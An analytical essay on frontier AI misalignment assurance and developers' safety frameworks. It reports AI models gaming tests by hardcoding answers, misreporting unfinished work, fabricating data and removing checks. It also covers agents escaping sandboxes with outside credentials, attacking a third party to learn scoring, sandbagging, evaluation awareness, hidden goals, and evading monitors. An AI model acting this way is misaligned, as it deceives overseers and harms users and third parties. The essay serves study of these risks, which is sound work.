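# The lack of an accepted method for showing that a frontier AI model is not misaligned

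## What it means to say that a model is not misaligned

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In late 2026, examples include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which write and run software, use other programs as tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the broadest sense, a model is misaligned if it tends to act against what its developer or user intends.

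Most companies that build frontier models have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents rely heavily on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must apply set safeguards. Thresholds suit misuse, where a person does harm with the model's help, better than misalignment, where the harm begins with the model's own conduct. The frameworks' commitments on misalignment are also vaguer. Some critics come close to concluding that nobody can yet show that a model is not misaligned, so the decision to build or release one rests on the developer's judgment. How much of that is right depends on what "not misaligned" means, and people use the phrase for at least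 three different claims.

### What a model can do and what it would do

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, including whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its propensities are what it tends to do when it is free to choose, including whether it would act against its developer.

Evaluators have a fairly settled way to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They give the model problems like those a weapon-maker would have to solve and compare its score with that of human experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, gives an expert score of 22% on one virology test and places the model roughly level with the experts. For a while, developers could also use low scores to make a simple argument for release, that a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe. Transformer's *The way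 we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this argument in early 2025.

Capability tests also have gaps. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that represents only their own views, points out that a test score is a lower bound on ability, since a later user or further training may draw out more. But evaluators can at least try to raise that bound. The danger is a determined person working with the model, and evaluators can make a similar effort by giving the model better tools, training it further on the task or bringing in specialists.

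Evaluators cannot test propensity in quite the same way. Instructing a model to sabotage a project shows whether it can, but not whether it would without being told to. To learn that, evaluators have to build a situation in which sabotage is possible and perhaps tempting, then see what the model chooses to do. The result may not hold in other situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that the company cannot put a model in every environment it might meet, and so relies on proxies. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 independent trials and see no sabotage. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate below that, a model that handles millions of tasks could still commit sabotage many times, and the bound applies only to situations like the ones in the trials.

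Small changes in the situation can greatly change how a model behaves. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how often models use harmful tools available to them, OpenAI's o3 did so in 2.2% of standard tests and its o4-mini in 7.8%. Under pressure, the rates for models with similarly low scores rose to as much as 59.3%. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that anyone relying on such a test therefore needs some reason, independent of similar tests, to believe that the model is not gaming it. A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, such as a biology quiz, so confidence in capability scores depends partly on knowing what the model is inclined to do.

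Methods for measuring propensities are also less developed than those for measuring capabilities. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), researchers increasingly estimate capabilities as underlying traits that carry over from one benchmark to another, while most measures of propensity are still plain averages of some observed tendency. The paper offers a mathematical model to close the gap, and its experiments find that propensities predict differences in performance between systems of similar ability. But the four propensities it measures are far from sabotage: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of giving opinions on things outside one's knowledge. Meta acknowledges in its report that realistic tests of propensity are hard to build, and offers a single assessment of honesty as a first step, along with some work on power-seeking and resistance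 to correction.

This mattered less while models were weak. In the Transformer article, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that arguments from inability would fail within about a year. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry under its framework, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The developer of such a model has to argue either that the safeguards around it would hold or that the model would not do the harm in the first place.

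### Three claims under one phrase

In the strictest sense, "not misaligned" means full compliance, where the model never departs from the behaviour its developer has specified. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples of such specifications. One clear violation is enough to disprove full compliance, but no number of passed tests can prove it, because the claim covers everything the model might do.

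A narrower reading is that the model has no coherent dangerous goal. Coherent misalignment means a stable unintended goal that a model pursues across many situations, possibly while hiding it. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, defines a coherently misaligned model as one that behaves like a single, broadly consistent agent and in which misaligned computation helps cause most of what it does, even where its behaviour looks fine. In context-dependent misalignment, by contrast, only certain inputs bring out the bad behaviour, and the model is otherwise safe. Anthropic treats these as ends of a spectrum and suggests roughly measuring coherence as the fraction of all possible inputs that would set off misaligned computation, as judged by someone with a perfect view of the model's internals. Nobody has that view, and Anthropic adds that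 even with it, deciding which computation counts as misaligned might not be simple.

The company considers the coherent kind more dangerous, for several reasons. A model with a goal that is active nearly everywhere is more likely to act on the rare opportunity that matters. It can also combine many small actions, or prepare in one setting for something in another. And if its goal was active throughout training and survived, it may have learned during training to look well-behaved. But auditors also have more chances to find a goal that is active nearly everywhere. An audit can miss a fault that appears only on a narrow set of inputs, because the model really is behaving well in every case the auditors try.

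The remaining reading is low catastrophic risk: the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own actions. Anthropic splits this into two parts. To do harm a model must attempt the harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. As a formula:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Only the attempt term concerns the model's alignment. The success term depends on the model's skill and on the monitoring, access limits and security around it, so a developer can lower the risk without changing the model's motives. Any claim about the risk therefore applies to the model in its particular surroundings, and may no longer be true if they change.

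These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, so a developer can truthfully report that a model commits fewer violations and poses more danger. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned release so far on nearly every measure and, in the same passage, as probably the release with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up much harder climbs.

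### Four cases

A model that invents a source when a user asks for evidence falls short of full compliance on a strict reading, since no developer specifies fabricated references. Sources disagree on whether this is misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines misalignment broadly as any divergence from what developers or users intended, but classes invented facts as ordinary reliability failures. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* bases the distinction on motive, so an aligned model may try to do what the user wants and not be good enough to do it. Yet when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety and misalignment tests on each other's models in 2025, they tested for hallucination as well as scheming. Meta's report suggests one way to separate the cases,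 which is to check whether the output contradicts what the model has stored as knowledge. An invented source that does so looks more like dishonesty than error, though in either case it provides almost no evidence about hidden goals or catastrophe.

A model might cheat on a coding test by writing the expected answers into its program, so that the checks pass but the problem stays unsolved. Anthropic gives this as an example of what it calls direct misalignment. Training rewarded the trick, and the model repeats it in real use. The user did not want this, so the model does not meet the standard of full compliance, but the cheating does not by itself show that the model has a coherent dangerous goal. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that the models he works with (mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) oversell their work, stop early and claim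 to have finished, and often cheat on very hard tasks without making it clear. He calls this misalignment in a mundane behavioural sense. He does not think it comes from coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage, and suspects instead a jumble of habits that happened to do well in training. He says his usage is unusual, because it involves long autonomous runs on work that is hard to check. He still argues that a stronger drive to appear successful, in a much more capable model, could end in catastrophe.

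The third case is an agent that attacks an outside company to learn how the test it is taking is scored. This is roughly what the evaluation organisation METR concluded about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Such an agent is not fully compliant, but its aim is narrow and need not outlast the test. The case is therefore weak evidence for a coherent dangerous goal. It is much stronger evidence about catastrophic risk, because it shows that an agent can seriously harm third parties without a lasting hostile purpose. Consistent with this, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.1, published the following month, Anthropic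 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents were disclosed, and does not mention discovering a hidden goal.

The last case is a model that does hide a long-term goal. It is misaligned in the sense that worries people most, but its observed behaviour gives no sign of this. It might pass every test and have a cleaner record than the model that cheats at coding. Anthropic accepts that, in principle, a model could decide it must not be caught and do nothing suspicious for months after release, in which case a clean record would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. The company thinks this very unlikely for models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, because it would expect some earlier, clumsier model to have been caught hiding such a goal. It relies less on that reasoning for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger. According to CSIS, no study has demonstrated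 a lasting malign objective in a deployed frontier model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no sabotage of research in three Anthropic models, but cautioned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success.

### Which claim the developers defend

The developers' own publications show that their models do not fully comply. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview showed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases seemed to cover their tracks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures from a later test, which ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to contain a model's actions. Mythos 5.2 used credentials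 or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rate fell steeply, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

OpenAI's record is similar. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, states that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. According to HeadTopics' Japanese summary of OpenAI's post on measurement, OpenAI's audits, in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour, found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that stood in their way and fabricated substitute data without telling the user. The problem extends beyond these two companies. In July 2026 Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described staged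 cases involving several developers' models, in which some models secretly changed the work and others intervened without permission but disclosed it.

Many of these settings were artificial, and most of the sandbox tasks had no solution except escape, which is a fair objection to reading the percentages as rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The results are still incompatible with full compliance, which allows no exceptions, but no major developer seems to be claiming that. Anthropic said in April that it did not believe Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, and that the overall risk was very low. OpenAI is more guarded, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and so depends heavily on containment at that stage. That argument for low catastrophic risk relies mostly on the success term.

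### Assurance, standards and the argument from their absence

A developer's belief that its model has no dangerous goal is not yet assurance. Assurance means evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated safety claim and that others can challenge. An arrangement from November 2026 gives an idea of what this looks like. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

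- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions;
- strong tests and adversarial probing do not bring out subversion;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Each claim is specific enough to be wrong, and Apollo will publish its conclusions, including the questions it could not assess.

A standard is a stated requirement that several developers share, with an agreed way for someone else to check whether a developer meets it. Apollo's four claims are not a standard, because they concern one company and no rule sets how much evidence would be enough or what happens if a claim fails.

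With those terms in place, the critics' conclusion can take the form of an argument in five steps:

1. A standard needs an agreed way to tell whether a developer meets it.
2. There is no agreed way to tell whether a frontier model is misaligned.
3. So no standard for this risk is possible now.
4. Without a standard, only the developer's judgment decides.
5. So the handling of this risk rests wholly on that judgment.

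It is hard to find anyone who defends all five steps in this form. Collman and colleagues probably come closest. Reviewing the frameworks of five developers in 2025, they argued that the companies treat test results as more conclusive than they are, barely allow for false negatives and do not quantify the remaining risk. They contrasted this with nuclear power and with NASA, which publishes estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would stop a project. But their remedy conflicts with step 3. They want developers to state their uncertainty in figures, including guesses, so that outsiders can challenge the figures, and this could be required today without any test for misalignment.

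Mowshowitz comes close to step 4. In his *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he writes that Anthropic's marginal decisions about its risk categories are ultimately "a function of vibes": the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He thinks these judgments are mostly good, and he tentatively agreed with the rating of "low" for misalignment. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a similar position across the industry, where companies call for independent assessment and common standards but still do much of the testing themselves.

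Some people dispute step 2 directly. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which sets out a plan called Bumpers, hypothesizes that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal it in time. Others doubt that the underlying danger is as large as the argument assumes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, and that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a middle position. It considers it increasingly unlikely that pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) produces a coherently misaligned model, but it gives its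 writer's earlier estimate of a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from later training that rewards results on long tasks in the world. Lower odds of misalignment would make a standard less urgent, but they would not supply the agreed test that is missing according to step 2.

The meaning of step 2 also depends on what "misaligned" means. If the word means any departure from full compliance, there is an adequate way to tell, and every frontier model fails. If it means having a coherent dangerous goal, the step looks strong, because the model of most concern is the one that would pass. If it means posing a catastrophic risk, the answer is less clear. Anthropic has a method and reports that the risk is "low", but there is no agreed scale for "low" that another company or a regulator could apply.

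Step 3 assumes that a standard for this risk would require proof about the model itself rather than, say, a set level of containment. Step 4 assumes that nobody outside the company can judge the evidence until a standard exists. Apollo's work at OpenAI is an early, limited test of that second assumption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but Mowshowitz judges that the November agreements fall short of that.

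## How developers' frameworks treat misuse and misalignment

Safety frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to written rules on misuse and misalignment, and they generally treat misalignment more vaguely. But their misuse commitments are much less precise than this comparison suggests, and some of their misalignment commitments are in effect capability thresholds.

OpenAI has published two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, describes which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards it expects to need. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets new duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious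 risks, so the newer document supplements the older one.

### OpenAI's tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. OpenAI also includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. For every risk except manipulation, the company defines three tiers of rising capability, which come to roughly this:

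| Tier | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps about as much as public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack | The model offers little beyond what a search engine finds, or gives experts minor help | The model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
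| 2 | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | The model does long tasks at about expert level and can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | The model builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help | The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

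The weapons tiers mostly track who could do harm with the model's help. To reach tier 2, a model must give a novice some advantage over the tools available in 2021. The loss-of-control tiers also describe abilities. A model on tier 2 could plant a subtle software flaw that survives expert review, but the definition does not depend on whether it would. An obedient model and a scheming one with the same skills therefore belong on the same tier. OpenAI can use the tiers to judge when misalignment would be dangerous, but not whether a model is misaligned in any of the three senses from the previous section.

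Basing tiers on abilities has some merit, because evaluators can test abilities more directly than propensities. However, a model can deliberately underperform and be placed on a lower tier than it should be. The better a model is at evading evaluations, the weaker the evidence from a low result. This problem is part of the definition of tier 3, since a model qualifies partly because monitoring can't reliably catch it.

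OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. It does not call the cyber and weapons tiers exploratory. The exception for self-improvement is a little puzzling, since none of the three tier descriptions mentions self-improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains more definite thresholds for AI research.

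OpenAI's approach to some misuse risks is also less firm. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is largely a misuse risk and includes using a model to run an influence campaign or interfere in an election. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The weapons category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but its upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, because OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Even the most developed tiers use words like "meaningful" and "reasonably" without giving figures.

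The procedure for deciding which tier a model has reached is the same for all of these risks. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it set beforehand. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached one, so the company also considers expert testing and outside evaluations. It then makes what it calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence. OpenAI reports that it has erred on the side of caution by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. After deciding on the tier, OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". It promises to document its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold, but does not specify what level of probability or harm would be too high.

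The document covers misalignment more broadly than misuse in one respect. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released, but they also apply in some cases to models it uses only internally, and those cases concern the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### What OpenAI accepts as a safeguard

The fixed lists of safeguards are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, not in the tiers. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it in a way that closely follows the potential for harm.

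The capabilities nearest to misalignment did not qualify. OpenAI put them in a second group, "Research Categories", along with nuclear and radiological threats. They are:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction;
- sandbagging, meaning performing differently in a safety test than in real conditions;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources;
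- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code.

For these categories, OpenAI promises further research and lists a "potential response" to each. It says that its accounts of how autonomy and replication would lead to harm are not yet mature enough for full tracking. Its definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards refer to a model's propensity as well as its ability, but both categories are in the part of the framework without thresholds.

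The safeguards required for a High rating differ by category. A model rated High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external release. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs the same safeguards, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a High rating in self-improvement, the table of thresholds requires only security controls, such as protecting the model's files from theft. This is odd if a model doing AI research has unusually good opportunities for sabotage. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as the potential response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High in any tracked category, and this might fill the gap. The cybersecurity entry is also ambiguous because it describes the danger as arising together with long-range autonomy. This wording became a point of dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

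OpenAI then sets out what it could claim in order to show that its safeguards are good enough. Against malicious users there are three possible claims: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring stops them before they do too much harm, or the people with access are trustworthy. Against a misaligned model there are five:

- **Lack of autonomous capability.** The model cannot carry out the harm by itself.
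- **Value alignment.** The model applies human values in new situations without instructions, and has shown few enough signs of deception or scheming.
- **Instruction alignment.** The model follows instructions consistently, even vague ones, and the instructions rule out the routes to severe harm.
- **System oversight.** People and other AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent them.
- **System architecture.** The model lacks the access or persistence that it would need to do the harm.

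OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with one or more of these claims. Only value alignment and instruction alignment concern the model's alignment, and the other three could be true of a model with terrible goals. On paper, OpenAI can therefore already address the risk from misalignment without showing that the model is aligned. This is a problem for the third step of the argument in the previous section, which infers from the lack of a test that no standard is possible.

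For misuse, OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort it takes to get a prohibited answer, how common such breaches have been in earlier releases, and how long the company needs to fix one. For value alignment, testers would build situations and requests that probe the limits of the model's values, and any harmful action would count as evidence of misalignment. OpenAI would also check that there were no significant unexpected failures in past use. Here too, finding no problems would prove little, and no one outside OpenAI could check whether signs of scheming are "sufficiently minimal".

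The suggested tests of oversight are about as concrete as those for misuse. Testers could train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or act as one themselves, and see whether the monitors catch it at a high rate. To test the architecture, they could give a model weakened versions of the security controls and see whether it breaks out. None of these tests requires knowing the model's goals. But OpenAI does not say what catch rate would be high enough, and it presents the safeguards for both misuse and misalignment as illustrations, not as a checklist it must follow.

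Version 2 of OpenAI's framework specifies no safeguards against misuse or misalignment at the Critical threshold for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. It commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it did. It has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. For such a model, version 2 on its own clearly requires OpenAI to stop development but doesn't specify what would be enough to resume it.

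### Anthropic's affirmative case and strong argument

Anthropic's earlier commitment on misalignment was more definite than its current one, but narrower. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) matched capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standards. It would then test whether its safeguards withstood persistent attempts at misuse and whether its security protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft by non-state attackers.

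Anthropic tied its commitment on misalignment to a threshold for AI research. It promised to develop an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The case would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels, with evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment and on measures such as monitoring. But Anthropic did not indicate how much evidence would be enough, and the trigger was again a capability, so a less capable model with worse tendencies would not have required an affirmative case.

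Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had gaps on misuse. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards for a model that could substantially speed up a state's weapons programme, but it left the details of those safeguards to a future update. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, though it promised to keep assessing them.

Anthropic (2026) concluded on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, which triggers the affirmative case. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5, and this was close to what the threshold would have required.

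Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For each threshold, a table in the new version lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The misalignment entry concerns "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. The obvious example is a model used widely inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

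For such systems, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the systems "will not carry out sabotage" that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Early on, the argument may be simple and rest mainly on what the systems cannot do. Later it would probably combine monitoring, limits on the systems' access, tests showing that they cannot sabotage work unnoticed, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

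The strong argument in version 3.0 improves on the affirmative case in some ways. It names the harm in question, considers how people use the model as well as what the model can do, and seems to apply at a lower threshold, a moderate capacity for subterfuge rather than the full automation of a researcher's job. But the obligation is weaker, because version 2.2 committed Anthropic to producing the affirmative case and version 3.0 only recommends the strong argument. Anthropic itself plans to publish regular Risk Reports describing its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

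Anthropic rewrote the misuse entries in the same style, calling for strong arguments from the industry but offering no guarantees of its own. In its own plans, however, it commits to maintain or improve existing protections against weapons within reach of people with basic technical training, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. For misalignment, it sets no comparable minimum and promises only to report.

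Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. That argument applies to unilateral promises on any risk, so it does not explain the firmer minimum commitment on misuse. A likelier explanation, though Anthropic does not give it, is that the company had working misuse filters whose strength it could promise to preserve, but nothing equivalent for misalignment.

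Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model, roughly, as one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed until it has one or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.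 That seems a fair description of the text, although an April 2026 amendment made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

In version 3.0, Anthropic is also unusually direct about the problem with strong arguments. It says that one actor's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments are adequate. So Anthropic would accept outside judgment in principle, and agrees that its own document lacks the shared test that a standard needs.

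### Later changes to Anthropic's policy

Amendments to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) since February have made its treatment of misuse and misalignment more precise, but unevenly. By version 3.4, in July, the sabotage entry had been renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but the argument Anthropic recommends had not changed.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, had become much more exact. In version 3.0 it covered models that could significantly help threat actors towards catastrophes far beyond COVID-19. The newer wording covers models that could replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team would no longer have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes specify that "small" means something like hundreds, that the team might have millions of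 dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the weapons could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. They also set the baseline for comparison as a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Evaluators could still disagree about whether a given model qualifies, but they would be using the same definition.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a misuse goal with a built-in test. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters, and the goal was to develop an internal method that found at least as much as all the participants combined. The company built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so this is still self-assessment, but it had set in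 advance a benchmark that it could have failed to reach.

On alignment, Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it will systematically assess Claude's behaviour and propensities, using evidence from inside the model and adversarial exercises that test its auditing methods. It does not say how well the auditors have to do. It is easy to imagine a threshold like the one for misuse, such as a minimum share of deliberately planted flaws that the auditors must find.

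On paper, the policy is stricter for models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends an argument that developers have not trained them, deliberately or inadvertently, to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It adds that analysts should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows what a strong argument might look like in practice. It builds the case on misalignment from eight claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The policy does not require that structure, and another developer could follow the same recommendation with a much less detailed document.

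### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has the same split between misuse and misalignment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and judged Google DeepMind's to have the broadest coverage, including cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI research. The framework also has separate levels for instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out steps that serve a goal, which could include getting around human control. But the company describes its misalignment levels as exploratory and illustrative, and for that reason sets no explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept. For models at the higher level of instrumental reasoning, it says only that it is actively researching approaches.

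Google DeepMind's framework is more definite about theft than about misuse. For theft, it ties capability levels to a published security scale from the research organisation RAND and gives reasons for each pairing. For misuse, it lists measures that its safeguards "may" include. Its misuse thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm".

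Google DeepMind's main procedural commitment is to review safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its September 2025 framework, the company promised such a review before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant capability level. It also extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, a trigger similar to the one for Anthropic's old affirmative case. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 50%, the highest score among twelve companies, on the narrower question of whether a company shows that its safeguards keep risk below the level it will tolerate, partly because of the detail it gives on what goes into these cases.

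xAI tried something that the others had avoided, a number. In its framework of August 2025, the company made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark first establishes what a model gives as the truth when nothing is at stake. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient, and counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the earlier one. An honest mistake does not count, because the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

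This limit shows that a rule on a symptom of misalignment can be checkable. Anyone with access to the model could test whether it passes, which isn't true of a requirement for a strong argument. But the limit is extremely loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass. Even a much tighter limit would cover only one kind of misconduct in one kind of situation. A model with a hidden long-term goal might answer all the questions honestly because lying would gain it nothing, or because it recognised the test. Failing would be good evidence that a model deceives under pressure, but passing would be almost no evidence about sabotage or coherent misalignment.

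Stelling and colleagues found no stated tolerance for loss of control in xAI's framework, presumably because a benchmark score does not indicate how much harm the company would accept, or at what probability. xAI does name a scale of harm for misuse: more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds for misuse, but xAI removed them from the final version. By then the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

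### How twelve frameworks scored

Comparing the wording of only a few documents can allow convenient examples to be picked. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and a second scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

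Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. (One of their tables gives 51% instead, because it uses 28% for the group on analysing risks, while the summary uses 39%. Averaging the four groups with the higher figure gives 54%.) A company could therefore improve its framework considerably by copying its competitors, but it would still miss nearly half the marks.

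The criteria separate safeguards against misuse from "assurance processes", the measures against loss of control. This makes the study the most direct test of whether developers treat misalignment more vaguely than misuse. On safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40%, and the rest scored between 10% and 30%. On assurance processes, OpenAI scored highest with 30%, nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, and the median was 6%. Assurance processes were the weakest area among the criteria on treating risk. Most companies described open research questions instead of the plans the criteria called for.

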